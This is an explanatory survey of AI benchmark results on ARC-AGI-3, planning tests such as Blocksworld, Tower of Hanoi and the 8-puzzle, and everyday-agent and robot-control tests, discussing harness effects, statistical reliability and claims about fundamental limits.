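A system that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. (In practice ARC Prize stops a model at five times the human number, to save money.) Later levels count for more. In a game of *n* levels of which the system completes the first *k*, its score is

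$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right),$$

and the total is the average over all the games. A system that completes four levels out of five but takes twice as many actions as people on each gets only 17% for that game. A low total can therefore hide a good deal of slow success.

Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize could include it if at least two of them finished every level. Saying that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that somebody solved each one, not that a typical person solves them all. The human action count for a level is roughly the median among people who completed it, so it excludes those who gave up.

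At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 led frontier models with a score of 0.50%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 0.40% and GPT-5.4 with 0.20%. By 24 July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for Astra on the same standard harness. Astra scored 99.9% on a second harness.

### Why the harness matters

A model playing one of these games may need hundreds of moves, and it has to remember what it has learned. The standard harness passes only the model's visible reply on to the next turn. The model can use the reply to leave itself notes, but it loses the hidden reasoning behind them. ARC Prize chose this minimal setup so that every company's models would play under the same conditions.

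OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objected that agents do best when they remember what they have done. OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, with two features switched on. One keeps the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, compaction, shortens the record of a long session so it still fits in the model's input. The model's scores tripled, and it completed all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

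When Astra came out five weeks later, ARC Prize tested it both ways. The "provider adapter" harness lets a model use the memory features its developer built.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning greatly affects Astra's score unless it has the developer's memory features, in which case it hardly matters. Without those features, Astra oddly scores higher with no reasoning than with a little. Astra could evidently work out nearly all of these games, and it was held back on the standard harness mostly by losing its own earlier work.

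ARC Prize had good reasons to distrust harnesses. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build some using only three of the public games, then tested them on the rest. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another. The harness contained a strategy that happened to suit the first game, so its designers deserved much of the credit for the high score.

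OpenAI's two settings are different, because they contain nothing about games and any programmer who uses the model can switch them on. The people who set the human standard also kept their memories between moves. The higher score seems the fairer measure of whether the model can learn a new game. The standard harness is still better for tracking progress over time, because it is the only setup ARC Prize has used to score models from the launch onwards.

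AI systems have not quite beaten ARC-AGI-3 on the original terms, but they have with the provider adapter, and by a clear margin. At maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96.0% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize writes that before the launch it had expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than people, even once they could finish the games. Instead, once a frontier model has learned how a game works, it generally uses about as many actions as a person.

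Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in that set, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game. ARC Prize does not say whether OpenAI had trained Astra on similar games, so the earlier doubt about practice on the format also applies to the test's third version. On 28 October 2026, EconoTimes still reported the same two scores for Astra. Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2*, from November, has no ARC-AGI result in its benchmark table for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

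### Shifted goalposts or a moving measure

After each success, ARC Prize has said that the winning system is not AGI and has turned to a harder test. Critics see this as moving the goalposts, because the conclusion stays the same however well the models perform. Some of ARC Prize's statements leave it open to this criticism. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues wrote that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovation "remain firmly within the realm of science fiction". Less than eight months later, Astra was learning unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people, which is a kind of efficient adaptation, though hardly innovation.

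Chollet and his team reply that they always meant the target to move. In the December 2024 post that announced o3's success, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can think of tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI," his team wrote about ARC-AGI-3, as quoted by The Decoder. On this view, each version of the test measures the same gap again.

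The timing supports them. Chollet began work on ARC-AGI-2 two years before o3, and ARC Prize released the first ARC-AGI-3 games in July 2025, when models were still doing badly on ARC-AGI-2. So neither test was a hasty response to models doing well on the previous one. ARC Prize also acknowledged o3 and Astra as major advances on the day it published each model's score.

The critics have a better case against the criterion itself. There are endless possible tasks, so someone who looks for one that people can do and models cannot will probably find it for a long time. The designers also pick tasks that current models fail, so a launch score of 0.5% is poor evidence of a lasting limit, as the following six months showed. The dated predictions that came with each version are more useful, and their record is mixed. Chollet was right that larger pretrained models would not solve ARC-AGI-1, but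 he was wrong to doubt that any language model would reach 80% within a year, and wrong about the number of actions.

ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and self-improving AI systems. Most people would not find either easy. If the next version takes that direction, it will not measure what the first three were built to track, which is the gap between people and AI on tasks that people find easy.

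## Planning: stacking blocks and Tower of Hanoi

In *planning*, as AI researchers use the word, the solver has to find a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. The solver knows all the rules, rather than having to discover them as in an ARC-AGI puzzle. Programs called planners have done this for decades by searching through possible sequences. Testers can therefore compare a language model with a planner, and use another program to check every step of the model's plan.

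Planning also gave rise to one of the bluntest fundamental-limit claims, that language models can't plan.

### One problem in two wordings

The standard example is Blocksworld, in which a robot hand can pick up a block from the table, put it down there, unstack it from another block or stack it on another. The hand holds one block at a time and can lift only a block with nothing on top of it.

Suppose that block C sits on block A, and block B stands beside them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A solver who begins by putting A on B will have to take A off again to get B onto C. The shortest plan builds the tower from the bottom:

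1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put down C.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

Researchers can disguise the problem by changing only its words. "Pick up" might become "attack", "put down" become "succumb", "stack" become "overcome" and "unstack" become "feast". A block that sits on another block "craves" it, a block with nothing on top has "province", a block on the table has "planet", and when the hand is empty there is "harmony".

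The solver now reads that C craves A, that A and B have planet, that B and C have province, and that there is harmony. It must make A crave B and B crave C. The prompt gives the conditions and effects of each action. For example, the solver can feast C from A only if C craves A, C has province, and there is harmony. The answer is the same plan as before: feast C from A, succumb C, attack B, overcome B on C, attack A, overcome A on B.

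A planner treats all names as arbitrary labels, so the original and disguised versions are equally easy for it. Recalling texts about stacking blocks helps only with the original, so the drop in score on the disguised version shows how much a model relies on familiar words. The test is harsh because words like "attack" and "feast" also mislead, and most people would find the disguised version harder too. A system that fails may therefore still be able to plan, but a high score is hard to explain by recall.

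### PlanBench and the claim that models only retrieve

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and his colleagues built a test called PlanBench in 2022. The part they have rerun most often has 600 Blocksworld problems, each with three to five blocks and a solution of 2 to 16 steps. Another set, Mystery Blocksworld, disguises the same problems by changing the words.

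Kambhampati argues that ordinary language models produce plans by *approximate retrieval*, meaning that they recall something similar to the plans in their training data and adapt it without working out whether each action is possible. He expected such models to remain poor planners and recommended using them as assistants. In his LLM-Modulo arrangement, a language model proposes plans and a reliable checker accepts or rejects them.

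*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported two years of results that fitted this view. The table shows scores for prompts without a solved example.

| Model | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.5% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% |
| o1-mini | 56.6% | 19.1% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% |

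Up to Llama 3.1, models had improved on ordinary Blocksworld but hardly at all on the disguised Mystery version. Valmeekam and colleagues found a similar gap even when the prompt included a translation that let GPT-4 turn each Mystery problem back into ordinary Blocksworld. GPT-4 scored 10% on these problems and about 35% on the ordinary ones, although a solver that used the translation would do equally well on both.

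OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024, and the team tested them within a week. On ordinary Blocksworld, o1-preview nearly matched a planner's perfect score. On the disguised version, it solved more than half the problems, where earlier models had solved almost none. The team then replaced the misleading words with random strings, in case the Mystery wording was in the training data, and o1-preview still solved 37.3%.

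It did much worse on longer problems. On 110 ordinary Blocksworld problems with 6 to 20 blocks, which take at least 20 steps to solve, it managed 23.6%. It also rarely noticed when a problem had no solution. The team changed 100 problems so that nobody could reach the goal, and o1-preview said so for 27 of them and wrote out a full plan for 54. (For the rest, it returned an empty plan without explanation.)

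The planner Fast Downward solved all 600 problems in every version, in about a quarter of a second each, while o1-preview took 40 seconds or more. Running o1-preview on 100 problems cost $42, compared with $0.65 for GPT-4o. These are good reasons to use a planner when one is available, but they don't show whether a language model can plan.

Valmeekam and colleagues did not count o1 as a counterexample to the retrieval claim. They called it a "Large Reasoning Model", fundamentally different from earlier language models, and guessed that it might search through chains of thought while answering. Chollet drew a similar distinction when o3 solved his grid puzzles. The distinction is partly fair, because Kambhampati's claim concerned models without reasoning training, and those did fail. But reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 are still language models, so the claim holds only for language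 models without that training.

### Competition problems

Problems with three to five blocks are easy for a planner, so a perfect score on them is little evidence of ability at harder planning. *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models at the level of the International Planning Competition, where researchers enter their planners to compete against each other.

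The test covered eight kinds of problem, or domains, from the 2023 competition, with 45 new tasks for each, 360 in all. The largest Blocksworld task had 477 blocks. Each prompt described the problem in PDDL, a formal language that lists the objects, the starting facts, the goal, and the conditions and effects of every action. It also included a checklist of common mistakes and two solved examples from other domains. Every model had one attempt per task and no tools. A program called VAL checked each plan, and a plan failed if it contained even one impossible action.

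The first version of the study compared three language models with LAMA, a well-known planner, which ran on a single processor core with 8 gibibytes of memory and a limit of 30 minutes per task. The researchers also ran every task with all names replaced by random strings. The table gives the number solved out of 45. LAMA's numbers are the same with and without the renaming.

| Domain | LAMA | GPT-5 | GPT-5, renamed | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro, renamed |
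|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stack blocks) | 28 | 21 | 12 | 21 | 28 |
| Childsnack (serve sandwiches, mind allergies) | 18 | 38 | 33 | 38 | 25 |
| Floortile (paint a pattern on a floor) | 10 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Miconic (run a lift) | 45 | 35 | 28 | 23 | 9 |
| Rovers (coordinate planetary vehicles) | 34 | 14 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Sokoban (push boxes onto goals) | 21 | 15 | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| Spanner (collect tools, tighten nuts) | 15 | 45 | 38 | 30 | 39 |
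| Transport (deliver packages) | 33 | 27 | 21 | 22 | 27 |
| Total of 360 | 204 | 205 | 152 | 155 | 146 |

GPT-5 and LAMA performed equally well overall. LAMA did better in five domains and tied in one, but GPT-5 made up the difference in Childsnack and Spanner. In Spanner, a person would probably see at once that it helps to collect every tool on the way to the nuts. A planner that doesn't use this strategy must search for a plan, whereas a language model can write the same kind of plan for 10 nuts or 400.

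Corrêa and colleagues later revised the study under a new title, with more language models and three classical planners. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, solved none of the 360 tasks. GPT-5 still solved 205, but the best classical planner solved 234, so the earlier tie had depended on which planner GPT-5 was compared with. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. A lead of 11 tasks, with one attempt at each, is too small to show that language models plan better than classical planners, but the result does refute the claim that language models cannot plan.

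The renamed tasks provide the most direct evidence on Kambhampati's explanation. With renaming, DeepSeek's R1 solved 93 tasks instead of 157, a drop of 41%, and GPT-5 solved 26% fewer. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231, only 6% fewer than before. Much of the earlier dependence on familiar words has therefore gone, at least in this model.

Renaming doesn't rule out memory altogether. Corrêa and colleagues report that a model could recognise four of the domains even when random strings replaced the names. A model that identifies Blocksworld from its rules can use whatever it has learned about Blocksworld, and texts about some of the domains have circulated for decades. Still, the retrieval account did not predict that a model could recognise a problem by its structure alone, and the model must then write a correct plan for a task it has never seen.

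Some of those plans were very long. The language models produced several valid ones with more than 500 steps. (A later paper from Google DeepMind credits them with plans of 1,194 steps, but that figure is the length of LAMA's longest plan in Blocksworld and in Rovers.)

It is hard to tell how much of this came from larger pretraining, since the models differ in many ways. Inference compute clearly contributed, as Gemini 2.5 Pro used many more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks than on the ordinary ones. The GPT-5 runs in the first version cost about $100, and R1 needs an estimated 1,000 gibibytes or more of graphics memory, over 100 times what LAMA was allowed. Corrêa and colleagues say planners are several orders of magnitude more efficient than language models, and do not suggest that language models should replace them.

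The study also accepted any valid plan, even a roundabout one. It did not test *optimal planning*, which means finding the shortest plan and is often much harder.

### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, between o1 and GPT-5, six Apple researchers published a much more pessimistic result. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, argued that familiar mathematics tests may have leaked into training data and do not let a tester raise the difficulty in small steps. They used four puzzles that do:

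- In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding into the empty space or jumping over one checker of the other colour.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
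- Blocks World is the stacking problem again, with up to dozens of blocks.

Tower of Hanoi grows fastest. To move *n* disks, the solver moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the other *n* − 1 on top of it. If $M_n$ is the number of moves, then

$$M_n = 2M_{n-1} + 1 = 2^n - 1.$$

Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

The team tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a DeepSeek model, each with and without reasoning, as well as OpenAI's o3-mini. They sampled 25 answers for every puzzle size. The models without reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better on easy puzzles, and wrote less. Reasoning helped on medium puzzles, but every model's accuracy fell to zero on hard ones. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks in Tower of Hanoi. They mostly failed at River Crossing with three pairs of people, a puzzle that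 takes only 11 moves.

As the puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, the model also began to write shorter chains of thought, although it had plenty of tokens left. When the prompt included a solution procedure, the models still failed at about the same size.

Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, went further and saw the paper as support for an argument he had been making since the 1990s, that these networks generalise within the range of their training data but fail outside it. He also concluded from it that language models are no substitute for good conventional algorithms.

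Giving models the solution procedure was a weaker test on Checker Jumping than on Tower of Hanoi. The Tower of Hanoi procedure produces the correct moves in order, so a model only has to carry it out. For Checker Jumping, the prompt gave a trial-and-error search that tries every possible move and backs out of dead ends. Following that search step by step can take far more work than finding the solution another way, so it is unsurprising that it did not help.

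#### Did the models run out of room?

Critics soon objected that the test had measured how much a model could write. The best-known example is *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a short reply from the same month whose acknowledgments credit Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. The reply argues that the models stopped early because they could tell the answer would not fit, and that solution length is a poor guide to difficulty. It recommends letting models express a solution in other forms.

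By a rough calculation, this objection works for 13 disks but not for 8. Each move, written as three numbers in brackets, takes perhaps ten tokens. The models could write up to 64,000 tokens, so the 8,191 moves for 13 disks would not fit. The moves for 12 disks would not fit either if a model listed them once while reasoning and again in its answer, as the prompt encouraged. The list for 8 disks takes only about 2,500 tokens.

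Shojaee and colleagues removed puzzles with more than 12 disks from a revised version, and replied that the models failed well before they reached the output limit. On eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) supports their reply. It repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with a 30,000-token limit, and no answer reached it, so length was not the main cause of failure there either.

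A steady rate of small errors would explain much of the collapse, as it did with long sums. R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles. An error rate of 0.67% per move would give that result, and it would give about 3% for nine disks, or less than one success in 25 attempts on average. On a graph, that drop looks like a sudden failure. But a steady error rate can't explain everything, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. Something about the larger puzzle made its individual moves less reliable.

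#### Was the river crossable?

The other objection is that some of the River Crossing puzzles the Apple team gave models have no solution, as *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out. With a boat for three people, up to five pairs can cross, but six or more cannot, so failing to solve those larger puzzles is not a mistake.

Shojaee and colleagues do not state outright what size of boat the models had in those larger puzzles. The general description of the puzzle gives a three-person boat for more than three pairs, which would make six pairs impossible. In their reply to critics, however, they write that from six pairs onwards the best boat size is four, which "fundamentally changes the problem structure". They dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs from the revised version.

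The models were already failing River Crossing with three pairs, which is solvable, so the correction matters less than it might seem. Strangely, they could make 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi but went wrong around the fourth move in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models had seen few of the larger River Crossing puzzles in training because these are rare on the web. This fits Marcus's view and is probably the paper's most useful finding.

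His broader conclusion has held up less well. Within months, language models were writing valid plans of more than 500 steps, some of them for tasks in which every name was a random string. The failures of early 2025 therefore did not mark a general limit on how long a plan a language model can write. But these tasks were not the Apple puzzles, so the results don't show that any model has reliably solved Tower of Hanoi with eight disks.

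### Where models still fail

Later studies keep finding simple planning tasks that models get wrong. Most of these studies tested smaller or older models than Gemini 3.1 Pro, and some of the failures have little to do with planning.

#### Pushing one box down a corridor

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) reduced the box-pushing game Sokoban to its simplest form, a straight corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other and one box in between. The player only has to walk to the box and push it to the goal. The corridors were 5 to 100 squares long, and the models saw each one in four orientations, drawn with keyboard characters.

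DeepSeek's R1, GPT-5-mini and OpenAI's open model GPT-oss 120B did well on short corridors but became unreliable beyond 25 to 30 moves. (The description of the experiment names GPT-5, but the results are for GPT-5-mini.) In the longest corridors, models often repeated the same thought until they reached the 32,768-token limit. Monti and colleagues found that the models' chains of thought kept growing as the problems got harder, whereas the Apple team had found that models wrote less.

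A corridor requires no decisions, so a model can go wrong only by misjudging its length. The researchers trace most of the errors to counting, although the paper's summary refers to "a fundamental constraint on forward planning capacity". They also gave GPT-5-mini a planner as a tool, so that it only had to describe the map and the planner would find the moves. Its scores improved only modestly, mainly because it described corridors of the wrong length, and the planner then correctly solved the wrong problem.

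This failure is closer to miscounting letters than to bad planning. It is still a weakness in a system that has to read a map, and an accurate planner cannot fix it. It is weaker evidence about the largest models, which the team did not test, and the OpenAI models it did test ran at medium reasoning effort. When the full GPT-5 received Sokoban as a list of facts in PDDL, it solved 15 of the 45 competition tasks, which are far more complex than any corridor.

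#### Sliding tiles

Failure on the 8-puzzle is harder to explain away. The solver has to put eight numbered tiles in order by sliding them around a three-by-three frame with one empty space. No starting position needs more than 31 moves.

Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, gave 50 of these puzzles to GPT-5-Thinking, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B. The models had no tools and had to return a complete list of moves. GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 30% when the prompt contained examples of a simple search method and 22% when the examples showed ordinary step-by-step solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one of the 50 in its best condition, and Llama solved none. The models often lost track of the board and tried to move a tile that wasn't next to the gap.

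The researchers then tracked the board for the models. At each turn, they showed the model the current board and the legal moves, asked for the best one, and made that move. No model solved a single puzzle within 50 moves. Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the models are weak at planning even when they don't have to track the board.

Another possible explanation for the zero is that the prompt contained the board, the legal moves and the previous move, but apparently not the model's earlier reasoning. A model that had found a complete solution would have had to find it again on each later turn. The standard harness for ARC-AGI-3 held back GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. GPT-5-Thinking solved 30% of the puzzles when it could plan the whole solution at once, so a score of zero with extra help suggests that the set-up also made the task harder in some way.

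The 30% is still a poor score, since a short search program solves every 8-puzzle almost instantly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's near-total failure is surprising given the 155 competition tasks it solved. Planning ability evidently does not carry over evenly from one kind of problem to another.

To find which planning skills language models lacked, Harsha Kokel and colleagues built ACPBench Hard, a 2025 test that breaks planning into smaller questions, such as which actions are possible now or which facts must become true at some point in any solution. The language models they tested, all from early 2025 or before, scored below 65% on most of these questions, and reasoning models struggled too.

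#### Finding the shortest plan

In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (April 2026), Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied optimal planning, which the competition study had excluded. They tested one language model, Gemini 3 Pro, on large Blocksworld problems and compared it with two planners, LAMA and one that guarantees the shortest solution. Each planner had 60 seconds per problem.

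They chose problems for which a formula gives the length of the shortest plan. In the main tests, each tower contains at most one of the blocks that the goal mentions. The solver can therefore clear the towers one at a time, placing the unwanted blocks on the table, and then build the new tower. Clearing away one block takes two actions and so does moving a goal block into place. If *T* is the set of goal blocks and *d(b)* is the number of blocks on top of block *b*, the shortest plan has

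$$2\sum_{b \in T} d(b) + 2(|T| - 1)$$

actions. In one of the smaller problems, the solver must put a block that lies under seven others onto a block that lies under three. The formula gives 14 + 6 + 2 = 22 actions.

LAMA had difficulty at about 25 goal blocks, and the other planner finished no problems in time. Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for some problems with more than 100 goal blocks. It also solved many problems in a version that described the towers as an abstract network without mentioning blocks, though it failed more often on that version. In successful answers, it used about 47 reasoning tokens per step of the plan, which suggests that it worked through the problem step by step.

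Bohnet and colleagues describe this as tracking the theoretical optimum "with near-perfect precision", but in their own test with many goal blocks, Gemini 3 Pro produced a valid plan for about 58% of the problems and the shortest plan for only 21%. The comparison with the planners also favors the model, because the planners search without knowing that one simple rule solves all of these problems, and a short program that applied the rule would be right every time.

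The researchers then put two goal blocks in each tower, so that clearing one could get in the way of clearing the other. Gemini 3 Pro still found a valid plan about as often, but the share of shortest plans fell to 10%, and its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. This suggests that the model switched to a less efficient method when it could not find the best order. Such plans are good enough for most purposes, but they aren't optimal.

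## Failures that remain in late 2026

A short program can copy text by character position or solve an eight-tile sliding puzzle, so users lose little when a language model does these things badly. Errors on everyday questions and office tasks matter more, and even the newest models still make them on several tests published in late 2026.

### Easy questions, asked again and again

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. In one, the model must count how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them (four). In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

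The questions form 136 families of four closely related variants. The top five models got 96% to 98% of single answers right. The exam's stricter measure, family pass^4, requires a model to answer all four variants correctly in each of four runs, for a total of 16 correct answers. The top five averaged 85.8% on this measure, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The lowest score among 12 representative models was 18.6%.

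A drop from 97% to 86% may look like a sign of erratic models, but independent errors would have produced a much larger one. A model that is right 98% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would get through a whole family with probability

$$0.98^{16} \approx 72\%.$$

At 96% accuracy, the figure would be 52%. The real scores are much higher, so the errors must cluster in certain families.

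Suppose a model gets 97% of its 2,176 answers right, leaving about 65 wrong, and passes 85.8% of the 136 families. Random errors would fall in about 52 families, but this model's errors fall in only about 19, with three or four in each. The formula for independent errors matched many models' carrying mistakes in long sums, but it doesn't fit here. A user would find such a model dependable on most easy questions and unreliable on a few, and asking one of those few again would help less than one would expect from 97% accuracy.

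Even so, the models could sometimes answer questions in these families correctly. The top five scored 100% on family pass@4, the lenient counterpart of the strict measure.

#### Mostly a problem of seeing

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning improved scores much less on visual tasks than on text and symbolic ones, plausibly because a chain of thought can only work with what the model has taken from the picture. A model that misreads a word's letters can spell the word out and count again, but if it overlooks a mug, reasoning about the mugs it did notice won't help. GPT-5-mini had a similar problem in the Sokoban corridors, where it gave an accurate planner the wrong map.

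Kelly and colleagues attribute the elementary failures to how researchers evaluate models, because most tests measure whether a model can solve ever harder problems, often with several attempts allowed. That may explain why developers overlook errors such as miscounting mugs, but it doesn't explain why models make them.

#### How the questions got in

The team started from elementary errors that users had posted on social media after model releases, then wrote new questions of the same kinds. They kept a question only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that a failure would look absurd in such a capable system.

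This filter selects for failures, as the Inverse Scaling Prize did, though fairly mildly. Five models with four tries each give 20 answers to a question. If every model were right 97% of the time, 46% of questions would still get at least one wrong answer and pass the filter. The exam therefore contains many questions that good models nearly always answer correctly. But it doesn't measure how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the team left out the questions that all five models got right on every try.

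The failure rate seems to be falling. Frontier models made "significant progress" on the exam over the previous six months, according to Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*. Some improvement was likely anyway, because the team chose the questions in May and June based on older models' errors. Google is also running a competition until 15 December for new questions that current models get wrong. If Google adds the winning questions to the exam, scores may stay low even as models improve, and only results on the original 544 questions will show the trend.

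### Everyday work with an agent

Humanity's First Exam consists of single questions, answered without tools. ShellBench tests consistency in longer tasks, where an agent must handle emails, calendars, receipts, outdated information and phishing attempts. Researchers from the OpenClaw Foundation, Red Hat, the University of California, Berkeley, and other organisations helped build it, drawing on more than 10 million anonymised interactions with AI agents.

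AI agents failed more than a third of all attempts at everyday tasks (UA.News, *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, summarising a TechCrunch report). The researchers ran each task three times under identical conditions. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but it succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks. If errors were independent, a model would need to succeed in about 79% of single attempts to succeed in all three runs half the time.

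Some mistakes would have serious consequences. In one task, the agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3% of cases. In another, they forgot a child's school pickup in 79.5% of cases. About 10% of the attempts that produced broadly the right result still broke at least one safety requirement, so a user who checked only the result would have missed the problem.

The harness affected the scores too, as it did on ARC-AGI-3. Meta's Muse Wonder Full succeeded in 56% of attempts in a harness called Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Claude Fable 5.2 in Pi but lower in Claude Code. The choice of model generally mattered more than the harness, although the harness made a bigger difference for stronger models. The researchers did not test several consumer products in their own software, so those products may do better or worse.

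Inconsistent agents have been a known problem since at least 2024, when τ-bench came out. ShellBench has only one round of results, so it can't show whether agents are becoming more consistent. Separately, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

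### Controlling a robot

Language models are worst at controlling robots, at least on complete jobs. Researchers have tried this since at least April 2022, when Google's SayCan had a language model break a chore into steps such as fetching a rag and going to the spill. In the autumn of 2025, the best model on the Butter-Bench test completed 40% of its tasks, compared with 95% for people. Jacobs's *LLMs tried to run a robot in the real world* describes the robot as a vacuum cleaner with a camera and a few simple commands, so the models did not have to control arms or fingers.

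#### Sixteen jobs, none completed

Robots' Last Exam, released on 28 November 2026, is much harder. Its designers took tasks from a database of occupations and rebuilt the workplaces in simulation, with liquids that flow, coffee grounds that pack together and scanners that read barcodes. A model receives an order, such as making a latte, but no step-by-step instructions. In the first round, nine models each attempted 16 complete workflows once in each of two modes, according to Sina's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026).

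In agent mode, the model moves two free-floating grippers and a camera. Claude Fable 5.2 completed five workflows, Claude Opus 5.5 two and GPT-6.2 Astra one. No model completed any of the same workflows in embodied mode, where it has to use a simulated two-armed robot, the Astribot S1, whose joints limit how it can move.

Each model had only one attempt per workflow, so a model that scored zero might still be able to succeed occasionally. A model with a 17% chance of success on each workflow would fail all 16 about one time in 20. But all nine models scored zero, which makes a success rate that high unlikely. The designers checked that the workflows were possible by having a reference agent with access to the simulator's internal state complete each one, but Sina's article gives no score for people or for software built specifically for robots.

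The designers blame the embodied failures on having to combine perception, planning and joint control. They attribute the low scores in agent mode to errors that carry over from one step to the next. If the model packs the coffee too loosely, for example, the next step starts from a bad position. They also tested 80 subtasks separately, each starting from a correct intermediate state. Fable 5.2 completed 46, according to Kiến Thức, a Vietnamese news site, and Opus 5.5 completed 39.

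The difference between subtasks and complete jobs is smaller than it looks. Eighty subtasks across 16 workflows is an average of five each. If every workflow required five steps and Fable 5.2 had an independent 57.5% chance at each, it would complete

$$0.575^5 \approx 6\%$$

of the workflows, or about one in 16. It completed five. Opus 5.5 also did better than this calculation predicts. Some jobs were probably easy from start to finish while others contained steps the models could hardly ever do, which would be another case of clustered errors. It may also have helped that Fable 5.2 checked its work and corrected mistakes as it went. It needed about five hours and 54 million input tokens per workflow.

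To test whether success in the simulator predicts success in the real world, the designers had GPT-6 Astra write control programs for pouring water, wiping a whiteboard and lifting a rubbish bag. They adjusted the programs in simulation, then ran them on a real two-armed robot. The programs succeeded 85.6% of the time, with success rates 8 to 13 percentage points lower than in simulation. This is good evidence that simulator results carry over for short tasks, but the robot was not the one in the exam and the tasks were much shorter than a complete job.

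#### A quick rise on shorter tasks

The results of a different test are more favourable. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports on a simulation that the company Artificial Analysis released on 25 November. Nine models wrote code to direct a humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks, while a separate controller kept it balanced. Each model had five practice runs per task. Scores are out of 100 and include credit for unfinished tasks.

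| Developer's model line | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Astra | 46.1 (GPT-6) | 71.0 (GPT-6.2) |
| OpenAI's Sol | 33.1 (GPT-6.1) | 53.7 (GPT-6.2) |
| Anthropic's Fable | 29.1 (5.1) | 57.5 (5.2) |

GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both came out in early September, so these two lines gained 25 and 28 points in under three months. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of its 100 attempts. Every model got full marks for steering around packages in a warehouse, but none put any laundry into a washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models placed five dishes in the rack. Grasping was the main difficulty. Whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, it did so by pressing the box between the robot's palms without closing the fingers.

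The software around the model also limits performance. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, Robocurve gave Astra tools for adjusting its speed and sending several commands at once. Without these tools, the system stood three bottles upright in 5 of 10 attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. With them, the same model succeeded in all 10 attempts and took 4 minutes.

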